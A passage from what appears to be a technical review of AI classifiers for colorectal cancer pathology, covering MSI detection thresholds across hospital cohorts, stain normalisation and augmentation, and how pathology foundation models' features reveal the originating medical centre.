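| Mannheim | 0.92 | 3 of 4 | 66% | 3 of 4 | 71% | 63% |
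| TCGA (US) | 0.91 | 57 of 61 | 55% | 52 of 61 | 62% | 46% |
| DACHS (Germany) | 0.89 | 208 of 210 | 16% | 205 of 210 | 31% | 46% |
| Munich | 0.88 | 31 of 33 | 43% | 30 of 33 | 58% | 35% |
| Düsseldorf | 0.85 | 23 of 25 | 41% | 21 of 25 | 57% | 23% |
| MECC (Israel) | 0.74 | 100 of 106 | 13% | 94 of 106 | 25% | 13% |
| **All** | – | **998 of 1,020** | **25.5%** | **976 of 1,020** | **38.6%** | **52.7%** |

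At the fixed threshold of 0.25, the networks ruled out 25.51% of patients and missed 22 MSI tumours. The network ranked Yorkshire's tumours very well, with the highest AUROC of all, but ruled out only 56 of the 805 patients there because 637 of the 693 stable tumours scored above 0.25.

A higher threshold would suit Yorkshire but worsen results in other cohorts. At a threshold of 0.5, the Yorkshire network still found 97% of MSI tumours. The QUASAR network found 85% and the NLCS network 66%, although their AUROCs differ by only 0.01. Each cohort had its own network, so some of this variation may come from the networks rather than the hospitals.

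Local thresholds doubled the share of patients ruled out, to 52.73%, but that figure is too optimistic as a forecast because Echle and colleagues set each threshold on the same patients they used to measure the result. The networks also missed 54 MSI tumours instead of 22, so part of the gain came from accepting more misses. The learned threshold uses no data from the test cohort, so it better indicates what a hospital without local MSI cases could expect.

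The threshold mattered even more for biopsies. Echle and colleagues tested the network that had not seen the Yorkshire cohort on biopsies from 1,530 Yorkshire patients. Its AUROC was 0.89, only 0.07 lower than on surgical specimens, whereas their 2020 network had lost 0.17 in the same kind of comparison. But at the fixed threshold of 0.25, the network would have saved few laboratory tests, because it ruled out only 6.10% of patients, compared with 44.12% at a local threshold.

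The AUROC in the Israeli MECC cohort was only 0.74, and changing the threshold can't fix poor ranking. Echle and colleagues suggest that the high share of MSI tumours or the patients' ancestry contributed, and they found no relevant difference in slide quality or file format. The share of MSI is a weak explanation, since it was 16% in MECC and 14% in TCGA, QUASAR and Yorkshire. A network trained and tested within MECC reached only 0.70, so the tumours there may be harder to classify or the labels less reliable. The low external result therefore doesn't by itself show that moving to a new site caused a loss. But the internal network had few training patients, and internal networks did worse than the external ones in seven of the nine cohorts.

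### Setting the threshold at each laboratory

MSIntuit, the commercial MSI classifier that gave consistent results on two scanners, uses a new threshold at every laboratory. According to *Blind validation of MSIntuit, an AI-based pre-screening tool for MSI detection* (Saillard, Dubois and colleagues, 2022), the company's team takes slides from 30 local patients known to have MSI and picks the threshold at which the classifier misses exactly one of them. Any later tumour that scores below the threshold is classed as microsatellite stable, and the rest go on to a standard test.

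The team fixed the analysis in advance and ran the test once, without knowing the patients' MSI status. It used 30 of the 600 consecutive French patients for calibration and measured performance on the others whose slides passed the quality check. In the 2022 preprint, sensitivity was 97% on the Ventana scanner and 95% on the Philips, with specificities of 46% and 47%. In the version published in 2023, the sensitivities were 98% and 96%, and the classifier missed 2 of 83 MSI tumours on one scanner and 4 of 86 on the other.

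These results describe the classifier together with its local adjustment. After the adjustment, a shift in all scores no longer lowers sensitivity, because the threshold moves with the scores. If a new laboratory's slides make the two groups harder to separate, the main effect is lower specificity, so the classifier rules out fewer patients.

Thirty MSI tumours is a small sample for setting a threshold. Saillard and colleagues write that, in tests on internal datasets, 30 were enough to make a sensitivity between 93% and 97% highly likely. But finding 29 of 30 is compatible with a true sensitivity from 83% to 99%, by the Wilson interval. If 12.9% of tumours have MSI, collecting 30 takes about 230 consecutive patients, and they acknowledge that this can be difficult for small centres. Their own test included patients from more than ten treatment centres, but a single laboratory platform prepared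 all the slides, so the test covered less variety than its size suggests.

### When the classifier may decline to answer

Some classifiers return no result for uncertain cases. *H&E-based MSI/MMR testing with AI in colorectal cancer* (Bass, Ntelemis and colleagues, 2025) evaluates one of them, PANProfiler Colorectal, on 3,576 slides from 1,243 patients at three UK institutions. The classifier labels each slide unstable (MSI), stable or indeterminate. The developers worked without the reference results, and researchers at the University of Leeds did the scoring.

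The classifier gave a definite result for 86.55% of slides, and 93.83% of those results agreed with the standard test. The second percentage excludes every slide that was too difficult for the classifier. Any classifier can raise its agreement by leaving more slides unclassified, so the two figures should be read together. Multiplying them shows that 81% of all slides got a result that agreed with the standard test. The table, calculated from the published percentages, shows what happened to the rest.

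| Standard test | Slides | Correct result | Wrong result | No result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unstable | 484 | 372 (77%) | 30 (6%) | 82 (17%) |
| Stable | 3,092 | 2,532 (82%) | 161 (5%) | 399 (13%) |

The classifier's sensitivity is 93% excluding the 82 unstable slides without a result, and 77% counting them as missed. If the hospital sends every indeterminate case for a standard test, those patients wait a little longer and the classifier misses 6% of unstable slides. If the hospital has no standard test available, it identifies only 77% of unstable slides.

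Bass and colleagues present the classifier as a diagnostic test that could replace much standard testing. In the counts, "unstable" results were correct 70% of the time. *ESMO basic requirements for AI-based biomarkers in oncology (EBAI)*, a consensus of 37 experts published by the European Society for Medical Oncology in 2026, recommends using AI substitutes for known biomarkers as pre-screening tests. Positive results would then need to be confirmed in the laboratory.

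The three institutions gave quite different results.

| | Leeds | Belfast | Cardiff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slides (patients) | 3,124 (791) | 398 (398) | 54 (54) |
| AUROC | 0.970 | 0.967 | 0.921 |
| Slides with a definite result | 88% | 71% | 94% |
| Agreement among those | 94% | 93% | 84% |
| Correct results among all slides | 83% | 67% | 80% |

AUROC and agreement, the two figures usually reported, don't show how often a classifier gives no answer. Both are almost the same in Leeds and Belfast, but the classifier gave no answer more than twice as often in Belfast.

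Bass and colleagues chose the model using other Leeds slides and set separate thresholds for Leeds and Belfast using slides from other local patients, so neither site was new to the system. They had too few slides to set a threshold for Cardiff, where agreement was lowest. The missing adjustment could explain the lower agreement, but the Cardiff estimate is imprecise, with only 51 definite results and an interval of 71% to 93%. Leeds supplied 87% of the slides, so the overall figure of 93.83% mostly reflects performance after local adjustment. Leeds also contributed about four slides per patient, so intervals that treat slides as independent are too narrow.

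Before the test, Bass and colleagues excluded 1,234 of the 4,810 images they received. Some had no reference result for MSI, and others had faults such as folds, blur or too little tumour. In routine use, a hospital would have to rescan or replace the faulty slides, or count them as further cases without a result.

### What can one external site justify?

A good result at one external site shows that a classifier can work outside its training hospitals. It supports use at that site, for the same kind of specimen, with the same scanner, threshold and rules for excluding slides. It is much weaker evidence that the classifier will work at other hospitals.

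The largest study of this uncertainty comes from heart disease. In *Instability of the AUROC of Clinical Prediction Models*, van Leeuwen, Steyerberg and colleagues (2025) analysed 469 models with a total of 1,603 external validations. The AUROC of a typical model varied between settings with a standard deviation of about 0.055. With a standard deviation of 0.05, the AUROC in a new setting remains uncertain by at least 0.1 in either direction, however many validations came before. After a single validation, the uncertainty is larger because that site may be unusual. The difference between two sites then has a 95% range of about ±0.14, even if both tests are large enough to make sampling error negligible.

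MSI classifiers don't seem more predictable. The nine AUROCs from Echle and colleagues have a mean of 0.89 and a standard deviation of 0.064, which gives a 95% prediction interval of 0.73 to 1 for a tenth cohort. About half of that standard deviation comes from MECC, but a hospital can't know in advance whether its patients will resemble those in MECC.

An average over sites also hides poor results at individual sites. With the learned threshold, the networks found 96% of all MSI tumours, but only 89% in MECC and 85% in TCGA. The large European cohorts dominate the total, and high sensitivity in Yorkshire does not help a patient at a hospital like those in TCGA. A threshold that seems safe on average may therefore miss too many MSI tumours at a particular hospital.

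The worst of many results will look bad partly by chance, so it needs a confidence interval too. In Mannheim, the network missed one of four MSI tumours, which proves very little. In TCGA, it found 52 of 61, and the confidence interval for its sensitivity, 74% to 92%, excludes the intended 95%.

### What should a hospital check on its own slides?

A hospital can begin checking a classifier without MSI labels by counting the slides it rejects or leaves undecided and looking at the rejected ones. In the French test, 2% to 3% of slides needed rescanning because of blur that pathologists had not noticed, as it was visible only at high magnification. A classifier can also miss MSI tumours when it accepts slides that should be rejected. Two pathologists reviewed the 22 MSI tumours that Echle and colleagues' networks had missed at the fixed threshold. Eight of the slides contained little or no tumour,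 and artefacts such as folds and overstaining had badly distorted another seven.

A hospital can also compare its scores with those from the developer's validation. If more tumours score high, the cause may be a larger share of MSI or a change in the images. *Automatic dataset shift identification to support safe deployment of medical imaging AI* (Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues, 2024) presents a way to tell these apart for X-rays, mammograms and photographs of the retina, though no colorectal version seems to exist. The program estimates the class frequencies in the new images from the classifier's outputs, resamples the validation images to match, and checks whether the image features of the two sets still differ. If the difference disappears, the program attributes it to class frequencies, but if it persists, the images themselves have changed.

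Comparing only a classifier's outputs can miss a change of scanner. With 250 mammography exams, Roschewitz and colleagues detected 25% of scanner changes from the outputs and at least 80% from image features. They warn that correcting for class frequencies when the images have changed can seriously harm calibration. Their method estimates those frequencies from the classifier's outputs, which a change in the images can distort. It also can't detect a change in labelling rules, because it uses no labels.

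Measuring sensitivity requires patients with a known MSI status. Hospitals that already test every colorectal cancer for MSI, as guidelines recommend, can run the classifier on consecutive past cases and compare its results with those tests. The sample should include slides that failed the quality check, and biopsies need a separate sample. If the classifier detects 95 of 100 MSI tumours, the 95% confidence interval for sensitivity is 89% to 98%. If 12.9% of patients have MSI tumours, a hospital needs about 775 consecutive patients to get 100 such tumours, so a smaller hospital may have to pool cases with others that use the same laboratory and scanner.

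If the hospital sets its own threshold, it should do so on one group of patients and measure the results on another. It should record the sensitivity, the share of patients ruled out and the share without a result.

Echle and colleagues also recommend repeating quality checks while a classifier is in use, because its predictions may drift. After a scanner replacement or a software update, a hospital can rescan a small set of old slides and compare the new scores with the old ones, provided the stain hasn't faded. To detect a change in staining, the hospital would have to cut and stain new sections from the same blocks.

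## Does correcting or varying colour restore accuracy?

A hospital whose slides differ in colour from a classifier's training images can recolour the slides to match before running the classifier (stain normalisation). Alternatively, the developer can randomly vary the colours of the training images so that the classifier relies less on colour (stain augmentation). Either method can recover much of the accuracy lost to unfamiliar colours. Augmentation is the safer default, but the two worked best together on one colorectal test set.

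### Optical density

Methods that separate the two dyes work with optical density, which compares the brightness *I* of a pixel with that of clear glass, *I*₀:

OD = −log₁₀(*I*/*I*₀)

Ruifrok (2001) explains in *Quantification of histochemical staining* that the amount of dye determines the optical density (OD), a relationship known as the Lambert–Beer law. A layer of dye that lets half the light through has an OD of 0.30. Adding a second, identical layer reduces transmission from 50% to 25% and doubles the OD to 0.60.

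The effects of different dyes add in the same way. If haematoxylin lets through 50% of red light at a point in the tissue and eosin lets through 80%, together they let through 0.5 × 0.8 = 40%. Because the transmissions multiply, their negative base-10 logarithms add (0.30 + 0.10 = 0.40). This lets a program solve for the amount of each dye in a pixel.

### Macenko's method

The program first has to know the two dye colours, which vary between laboratories. In 2009, Macenko, Niethammer and colleagues, in *A Method for Normalizing Histology Slides for Quantitative Analysis*, showed how to find them from the image itself. The method, as researchers now use it, has eight steps:

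1. Convert every pixel to three optical densities, which makes it a point in three-dimensional space with clear glass at the origin.
2. Drop nearly white pixels, those with an OD below 0.15, because they contain too little dye to show its colour.
3. Find the plane through the origin that captures most of the variation. If the tissue contains only two dyes, all pixels should lie close to it.
4. Project the pixels onto this plane and measure the direction of each one as an angle. Mixtures lie between pure haematoxylin and pure eosin, because no pixel can contain a negative amount of dye.
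5. Take the 1st and 99th percentiles of the angles as the two dye colours. The true extremes would be too sensitive to noise.
6. Solve for the amount of each dye in every pixel.
7. Rescale the amounts so that the 99th percentile for each dye matches that of a reference image.
8. Combine the new amounts with the reference's dye colours and convert the result back to brightness.

Suppose a pixel has optical densities of 0.32, 0.53 and 0.28 for red, green and blue. The method finds that haematoxylin has the colour (0.6, 0.7, 0.4) on this slide and eosin has (0.1, 0.9, 0.4), so the pixel contains 0.5 units of haematoxylin and 0.2 of eosin. If the reference has 50% more haematoxylin and the same amount of eosin, the method changes the amounts to 0.75 and 0.2. It then combines them using the reference's colours, (0.7, 0.6, 0.4) for haematoxylin and (0.2, 0.9, 0.4) for eosin. The pixel's RGB values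 change from (122, 75, 134) to (69, 60, 106), a darker and bluer purple.

### Matching averages and learning a style

Reinhard's method doesn't separate the dyes. It converts the image to one channel for lightness and two for colour, then gives each channel *C* the mean μ and standard deviation σ of the reference:

*C*′ = σ_reference (*C* − μ_source)/σ_source + μ_reference

The reference values can also be averages over many images. *A Hybrid Swin Transformer and Texture Feature Framework*, a study of an animal disease, calculates these averages from the training images alone, so the test data don't affect the reference values.

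Reinhard's method, if applied to each patch separately, gives a dark purple patch full of lymphocytes much the same average colour as a nearly white patch of fat. Wagner (2025), in *Generalizable and Data-efficient Deep Learning for Computer-aided Cancer Diagnosis*, notes that colour-matching methods generally assume similar proportions of the two dyes in every image, an assumption that fails when tissues differ in the number and size of their nuclei. The loss of colour differences between tissues may explain why Reinhard's method was the only one that significantly weakened a colour-only classifier on NCT-CRC-HE-100K.

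Learned methods use a neural network to translate images from one hospital's style to another's. CycleGAN, a common example, trains a network *M* to turn images *x* from hospital A into the style of hospital B, and a network *N* to turn images *y* from B into the style of A. Two further networks try to tell translated images from real ones, and *M* and *N* learn to fool them. Since no tissue exists in both styles for comparison, training also penalises any change that a round trip doesn't undo:

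‖*N*(*M*(*x*)) − *x*‖ + ‖*M*(*N*(*y*)) − *y*‖

This penalty makes the networks less likely to alter the tissue but doesn't guarantee that they won't. If B's images contain more nuclei, for instance, *M* may add some to make its output more convincing. Wagner warns that CycleGAN can hallucinate structures. *Context-based Normalization of Histological Stains using Deep Convolutional Features* (2017) explains that the risk arises because such networks compute each output pixel from a whole neighbourhood. StainNet, a small network that imitates a larger network of this type, avoids the problem by recolouring each pixel separately.

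### Stain augmentation

Augmentation changes the training images instead. A common version separates haematoxylin from eosin using fixed dye colours, changes the amount of each at random and converts the result back to an ordinary image. For example, a nucleus with a red value of 64 has an optical density (OD) of 0.60. Changing the haematoxylin by up to 20% in either direction gives an OD from 0.48 to 0.72, which corresponds to red values from 84 down to 49. The label stays the same, so a network that relies on one exact shade of purple makes errors during training, and the training algorithm adjusts its weights to reduce them.

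Normalisation narrows the range of colours in the test images, and usually in the training images too, so that they match. Augmentation widens the range in the training images to cover the colours of the test images. Augmentation can be used without a reference image and without having to predict the next hospital's stain, but it can fail if that stain falls outside the widened range.

Randomly varying colour during training can also weaken a colour shortcut. If the changes are larger than the difference in eosin colour between two hospitals, the shade of pink no longer identifies which hospital a training slide came from.

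Augmentation adds no work when a hospital uses the classifier, whereas normalisation has to process every new slide. Jabar, Torkpour and colleagues (2026) timed 11 normalisation methods in *A Multi-Criteria Evaluation of Color Normalization Methods in Histopathology*. For 100,000 patches, StainNet took 6 minutes and Macenko's method took 19. Vahadane's method, which separates the dyes as Macenko's does, took more than 6 hours, and one based on a diffusion model took nearly 5 days.

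### The 2019 comparison

Tellez, Litjens and colleagues (2019) made the classic comparison of the two approaches in *Quantifying the effects of data augmentation and stain color normalization*. They trained 760 networks on images from one Dutch hospital, Radboud University Medical Center, and tested them on images with different staining, almost all from other laboratories. The tasks involved breast, lymph node, prostate and colorectal tissue.

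The colorectal networks learned nine tissue classes from 24 slides. One external test set was the 74 rectal cancer slides, from a laboratory in Hengelo, that Ciompi and colleagues had used to train their network. The other was Kather 2016, from Mannheim, with its classes merged into six. The table gives the AUROC averaged over classes. "Plain" training used only rotated and mirrored images, and "augmented" training also used small random changes to the two dyes and changes in brightness, contrast, size and sharpness.

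| Normalisation | Hengelo, plain | Hengelo, augmented | Mannheim, plain | Mannheim, augmented |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.556 | 0.973 | 0.701 | 0.895 |
| Macenko | 0.903 | 0.970 | 0.836 | 0.927 |
| Bejnordi (uses detected nuclei) | 0.930 | 0.966 | 0.890 | 0.940 |
| Learned by a network | 0.977 | 0.980 | 0.855 | 0.906 |
| Greyscale | 0.934 | – | 0.798 | – |

Without colour correction or augmentation, the classifier did little better than chance on the Hengelo data. All the augmentations other than stain variation together raised the AUROC only to 0.684, so most of the gain from augmentation came from varying the stain.

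Light dye augmentation without normalisation had the best average rank across all nine external test sets. Tellez and colleagues conclude that developers should always use colour augmentation and can omit normalisation with little loss of performance. The Mannheim results don't fit the advice on normalisation, because every normalisation method in the table improved on light augmentation alone, by 0.011 to 0.045. Stronger dye augmentation without normalisation also did better, at 0.920, as one would expect if some Mannheim colours lay outside the range covered by light augmentation. But the Mannheim set comes from only ten slides, and four of the nine test sets in the overall ranking are of lymph nodes, so neither result settles whether normalisation can be omitted for colorectal tissue.

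The right strength of augmentation is also uncertain. Tellez and colleagues recommend strong augmentation when the images are not normalised. Their results support this for changes in hue and saturation, but when they varied the two dyes, light augmentation ranked first overall and strong augmentation eighth. On lymph node slides, however, *Physics-Grounded Adversarial Stain Augmentation with Calibrated Coverage Guarantees* (2026) reports higher accuracy with strong dye changes (88.4%) than with light ones (80.4%), and notes that no principled rule exists for choosing the strength. Too much variation also produces unrealistic images. When *Stain Consistency Learning* compared augmentation methods on colon images, random dye changes gave the widest range of colours but also the most unrealistic images, especially for poorly stained tissue.

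### Comparisons since 2025

No colorectal study from 2025 or 2026 seems to compare the two approaches directly at a new hospital. The closest study, *Domain-generalizable oral cancer classification* (2026), is on mouth cancer. It replaced augmentation with normalisation, kept the network and training schedule the same, and simulated a test across several centres.

| Method | AUROC (± standard deviation over 15 runs) |
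|---|---|
| Stain augmentation | 0.894 ± 0.024 |
| Strong stain augmentation | 0.894 ± 0.025 |
| Reinhard | 0.883 ± 0.033 |
| Macenko | 0.865 ± 0.042 |
| Vahadane | 0.827 ± 0.037 |

The order matches the 2019 ranking, although the gap between augmentation and Reinhard's method is small compared with the spread between runs. The experiment didn't test normalisation and augmentation together, the combination that worked best on the Mannheim patches.

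Results from other organs are mixed. For outlining breast cancer in lymph nodes, *Pyramid-level training with stain normalization for breast cancer lymph-node metastasis segmentation* reports an overlap with the reference outline of 90.3% after Vahadane normalisation, 88.5% without correction and 87.9% with augmentation alone. These figures come from a validation set, and if its colours resembled those of the training images, augmentation could not have helped much. For ovarian cancer, *A comprehensive evaluation of histopathology foundation models for ovarian cancer subtype classification* reports that normalisation and colour augmentation both improved the performance of a network trained on photographs when it was tested on one external dataset, but most forms of preprocessing made it worse on another.

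Colour normalisation can improve accuracy without closing the gap between batches of slides. *Impact of stain variation and color normalization for prognostic predictions in pathology* used two batches of slides from the same lung cancer patients. A network trained on the first batch predicted the outcome correctly for 81% of test patients on slides from that batch and 53% on slides from the second. A traditional normalisation method raised these figures to 96% and 60%, so the gap grew from 28 to 36 points.

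Jabar and colleagues tested colour normalisation for finding and classifying nuclei. For each method, they trained a network on images from many organs and tested it on six other collections, two of them from the colon. On a scale from 0 to 1 that combines detection with the accuracy of the outlines, all 11 methods averaged 0.33 or 0.34. Every method scored lowest on Lizard, one of the colon collections, while the other, CoNSeP, was among the two collections with the highest scores. CoNSeP has the same pixel size as the training images, but Lizard's pixels are twice as wide, so nuclei look half as wide. Scale probably explains part of the difference, and recolouring can't correct it. The experiment doesn't show how much normalisation helps overall, because Jabar and colleagues report no score for uncorrected images alongside the 11 methods.

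Colour can also affect accuracy within one colorectal collection. *How Good is my Histopathology Vision-Language Foundation Model?* (2025) used patches from the NCT-CRC-HE slides to test models that match images to text. Performance was 2% to 12% lower on the uncorrected version than on the normalised one. *When Do Histology Foundation Models Need Geometric Test-Time Augmentation?* (2026) reports that foundation models had an average balanced accuracy of 86.9% on the uncorrected version and 94.0% on the normalised one. But when Rodrigues and colleagues trained a network separately on each version, it did about equally well on both. Accuracy may therefore depend on whether the colours match those in the training images, rather than on whether the images are normalised.

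### How recolouring goes wrong

Macenko's method assumes that every image contains exactly two dye colours. A patch full of blood is almost entirely red, but the method still labels one end of the patch's narrow colour range haematoxylin and the other eosin. When Ciompi and colleagues applied it to the Mannheim patches, blood cells lost their red colour completely, whereas Bejnordi's method kept much of it. Macenko's method also failed on three patches of fat, probably because so few pixels remain after the nearly white ones are removed. Overall accuracy was still similar, at 74.0% with Macenko's method and 75.6% with Bejnordi's, so a serious fault in one class can go unnoticed in the average.

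The result also depends on the reference image. If the reference contains twice as much haematoxylin as the new slide, every optical density in a nucleus doubles. Neighbouring pixels with red values of 64 and 72 become 16 and 20, which halves the difference between them. Averaging several references reduces the dependence on any one image. Ivanov, Barbano and Grangetto (2024), in *Multi-target stain normalization for histology slides*, adapted Macenko's method to use several references and tested it on outlining nuclei in colorectal images. Jabar and colleagues found only small gains over the original method.

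Clipping occurs when a pixel's colour falls outside the range between the two estimated dye colours. The program then calculates a negative amount of one dye, which can make the optical density negative, as if the tissue were brighter than clear glass. An optical density of −0.05 corresponds to a brightness of 286, but the file can store values only up to 255. Patches in NCT-CRC-HE-100K have lost detail this way.

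Khan and colleagues measured how well normalisation works on colon sections stained by 66 laboratories. They compared each recoloured image's colour with the reference and its structure with the original image. They also compared the features that a general image network extracted from the recoloured images with those it extracted from the reference.

| Method | Colour overlap with reference (1 is best) | Structure preserved (1 is best) | Feature distance from reference (lower is better) |
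|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.739 | – | 97 |
| Histogram matching | 0.906 | 0.951 | 100 |
| CycleGAN (better of two versions) | 0.869 | 0.860 | 96 |
| Reinhard | 0.839 | 0.968 | 92 |
| Macenko | 0.817 | 0.891 | 135 |
| Vahadane | 0.726 | 0.989 | 150 |

Vahadane's method preserved structure best but left the colours slightly further from the reference than no correction. An unchanged image would score a perfect 1 for structure, so that measure means little on its own. Macenko's method brought the colours closer to the reference but moved the network's features further from it, although the distances varied a lot between slides. None of these measures shows how well a tissue classifier would perform.

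Normalisation can also alter areas that contain no tissue. Jabar and colleagues replaced parts of slides from six organs, none of them the colon, with near-white pixels and then normalised the images. Reinhard's method and StainNet tinted the entire white area, while three other learned methods added texture to it. A fold in the tissue can also change the colours of the intact tissue around it, because the program includes the fold's dark band in its calculations. Reinhard's method was among the most sensitive to such faults, so laboratories should remove damaged areas before normalising.

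Even perfect recolouring does not remove differences in focus and compression, which is one reason networks can still identify the hospital after normalisation. Augmentation has the same limit if it varies only colour, but developers can also add random blur, compression and changes of scale.

### Do these methods hide useful colour?

Colour can be a sign of disease. Kheiri, Rahnamayan and Makrehchi (2026) point out in *Beyond Morphology* that tumour nuclei often contain more DNA and take up more haematoxylin. Using only histograms of hue, saturation and brightness, they reached a balanced accuracy of 74% on the nine tissue classes in PathMNIST, a reduced-size version of the NCT-CRC-HE patches. They also separated "normal" from "abnormal" patches with 87% balanced accuracy, but their abnormal group includes lymphocytes and debris, so this doesn't test how well colour identifies cancer.

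The greyscale results suggest that a network can use shape and brightness in place of most colour information. In the experiments by Tellez and colleagues, greyscale networks trained with varied brightness and contrast reached an AUROC of 0.972 on the Hengelo slides, almost the same as the 0.973 for colour images with light dye augmentation. On the Mannheim patches, the greyscale networks reached 0.884, compared with 0.895 for colour images with the same light dye augmentation and up to 0.945 when normalisation was added. Colour therefore probably helps somewhat, at least on some slides. These tests cover tissue classification, and the results could differ for MSI or for rare features such as pigment.

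The objection is weaker for differences between hospitals than for differences within a slide. A dark nucleus at a new hospital may contain more DNA, or the laboratory may have left the slide in haematoxylin for longer. A classifier can't distinguish these causes from the shade alone, so discarding the absolute shade loses little reliable information. Nuclei on the same slide received the same stain, so a difference between tumour nuclei with an OD of 0.9 and normal nuclei with an OD of 0.6 is informative. Macenko's method erases much of this difference when it rescales each patch separately, because it brings the darkest nuclei in every patch to the same level. Applying one correction to the whole slide keeps the ratio of 1.5. For classifiers that combine many patches, such as those for MSI, augmentation can also preserve the difference if all patches from a slide get the same random change.

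## Do pathology foundation models remove the problem?

Pathology foundation models reduce the problem but don't remove it. In the largest comparison so far, the features of all 20 models revealed which hospital a patch came from. A classifier built on such features can still use the hospital as a shortcut, and how often it does so depends on the model, the task and how the classifier combines patches.

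Pathology foundation models might reduce the problem because of the slides used to pretrain them. *Domain-generalizable oral cancer classification* explains that these slides come from many laboratories and scanners, so the models' features should be less sensitive to stain and scanner than those of a network trained on photographs.

One weakness of foundation models is that even millions of training slides may come from only a few places. Virchow2 was pretrained on 3.1 million slides from one New York cancer centre. *Atlas 2* (2026) describes models trained on 5.5 million slides from three institutions, two in Germany and one in the US. Large centres also receive slides prepared elsewhere, but the number of slides is still a poor guide to how many laboratories prepared them. *Benchmarking foundation models as feature extractors for weakly supervised computational pathology* (2025) suggests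 that variety may matter more than the number of slides.

The other weakness is the pretraining task. The network learns to match two altered versions of the same patch. Both versions share the slide's focus, thickness and compression, and whatever part of the stain the alterations leave intact. The network can use these traits to make the match, so training doesn't force it to discard them.

### Counting a patch's neighbours

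A patch's features place it at a point in a space with hundreds or thousands of dimensions, close to patches with similar features. If the features mainly reflect tissue, a patch's nearest neighbours should show the same tissue, whichever hospital they came from. The neighbours should instead come from the same hospital, whatever tissue they show, if the features mainly reflect the hospital.

Take a hypothetical patch of colon cancer from hospital A and its ten nearest neighbours:

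| | Colon cancer | Other cancers |
|---|---|---|
| Hospital A | 4 | 2 |
| Other hospitals | 3 | 1 |

The three colon cancers from other hospitals can be close to the patch only because of their tissue, and the two non-colon cancers from hospital A can be close only because of their origin. The remaining five neighbours share both properties with the patch or neither, so they provide no evidence about which influence is stronger.

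de Jong, Marcus and Teuwen (2025), in *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences*, turned this comparison into a robustness index:

*R*ₖ = Σᵢ Σⱼ **1**(*y*ⱼ = *y*ᵢ) / Σᵢ Σⱼ **1**(*c*ⱼ = *c*ᵢ)

Here *i* runs over all patches and *j* over the *k* nearest neighbours of each, *y* is the biological class, *c* is the medical centre, and **1** equals 1 if the equation in brackets holds and 0 otherwise. In the example, seven neighbours share the patch's cancer type and six share its hospital, so the index is 7/6, or 1.17. The index has no upper limit, and a value above 1 means that neighbours match on biological class more often than on medical centre.

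PathoROB, a later benchmark, uses a version that runs from 0 to 1. Grisi and colleagues give its formula as

RI = Σᵢ SOᵢ / Σᵢ (SOᵢ + OSᵢ)

where SO is the number of neighbours with the same biology from another site, and OS the number with other biology from the same site. The example gives 3/(3 + 2), or 0.60, and equal counts give 0.5.

Scores on the two scales aren't interchangeable. A score of 0.88 means the site dominates on the original scale but biology clearly dominates on PathoROB's. Neighbours that share both properties also count in both the numerator and the denominator of the original formula, which pulls the score towards 1. With 20 such neighbours instead of four, the example's original score would fall from 1.17 to 1.05 (23/22), while its PathoROB score would stay at 0.60.

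### Ten models, one score above 1

de Jong and colleagues tested ten foundation models on 2,000 TCGA patches of breast, colon, liver, lung and stomach cancer from five centres. Colon cancer supplied 500 of the patches. With *k* set to 50, only Virchow2 scored above 1, at 1.2. Its predecessor Virchow and the model UNI2-h scored 0.93, UNI 0.88, Phikon 0.84 and Phikon-v2 0.74.

Features that placed patches at random would score about 1 on the index, because an average of 21% of patches in this dataset match a given patch in cancer type and 21% match it in centre. The index therefore has to be read together with accuracy. A logistic regression on the features identified the centre for 93% to 99% of patches and the cancer type for 69% to 83%. Some patches may not contain enough tissue detail to identify the cancer type, which would make that task harder.

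de Jong and colleagues also traced the origin of wrong answers. They used a classifier that gives each patch the most common class among its neighbours, and looked at the neighbours responsible for each error. For breast and colon cancer, which all five centres had supplied, 20% of these misleading neighbours should come from the patch's own centre if the centre has no influence. With Phikon-v2, more than 95% of the closest ones did.

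A logistic regression could in principle ignore the features that reveal the centre, but it tended to misclassify the same patches that the neighbour-based classifier had misclassified because of their centre. This suggests that centre-related features caused errors in both classifiers, although some of these patches may be ambiguous and therefore difficult for any method.

### PathoROB

Researchers from the Berlin institute BIFOLD, the company Aignostics and two partner institutions published PathoROB in *Nature Communications* in June 2026. According to BIFOLD, it covers 20 models and about 100,000 patches, with 28 biological classes from 34 medical centres. The hospital a patch came from could be predicted from the models' features with 88% to 98% accuracy. In one example, a classifier confidently labelled a clearly malignant patch as normal because it came from a hospital the classifier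 associated with healthy tissue.

*PANDA-PLUS-Bench* (Ebbert and Della Corte, 2025) gives the preprint's robustness scores as 0.463 to 0.877 and cites a correlation of 0.692 between robustness and the amount of training data. With only 20 models, the 95% confidence interval for such a correlation is about 0.36 to 0.87. Models trained on more data often differ in other ways, such as size and training method, so the correlation doesn't show that adding slides would make a given model more robust.

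PathoROB has no separate colorectal score. Its patches show breast cancer in lymph nodes, oesophageal tissue, and several types of cancer from TCGA. One of the TCGA sets includes colon cancer, breast cancer and two types of lung cancer, and 1,440 of its 5,760 patches show colon cancer. Telling colon cancer from lung cancer is a different task from telling stroma from muscle, or MSI tumours from microsatellite-stable ones.

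Grisi and colleagues recalculated the index for 20 models on three of the PathoROB sets and added DINOv2-B, a network trained only on photographs. The table shows ten of the pathology models. The last row shows the index that features unrelated to tissue or site would get, calculated from the number of patches in each group.

| Model | Slides in pretraining | Breast lymph nodes | Four cancers (one colon) | Oesophagus |
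|---|---|---|---|---|
| GenBio-PathFM | about 177,000 | 0.84 | 0.76 | 0.96 |
| Virchow2 | 3.1 million | 0.81 | 0.77 | 0.95 |
| H-optimus-1 | over 1 million | 0.66 | 0.78 | 0.94 |
| CONCH | 21,400 | 0.66 | 0.80 | 0.95 |
| UNI2-h | over 350,000 | 0.52 | 0.71 | 0.92 |
| Midnight-12k | 12,000 | 0.48 | 0.90 | 0.94 |
| Prov-GigaPath | 171,000 | 0.38 | 0.68 | 0.71 |
| UNI | 100,000 | 0.11 | 0.67 | 0.88 |
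| Phikon-v2 | about 58,000 | 0.02 | 0.55 | 0.74 |
| Hibou-L | over 1 million | 0.01 | 0.58 | 0.62 |
| DINOv2-B | none (photographs) | 0.56 | 0.54 | 0.88 |
| Random features | – | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.29 |

More pretraining data doesn't guarantee a higher score. On the lymph node set, Hibou-L scored near zero after pretraining on over a million slides, while CONCH scored 0.66 with about 2% as many. The network pretrained on photographs scored higher than 12 of the 20 pathology models on the same set, so pretraining on tissue can evidently make features more sensitive to the site. However, the photograph network was also the least accurate at telling tumour from normal tissue.

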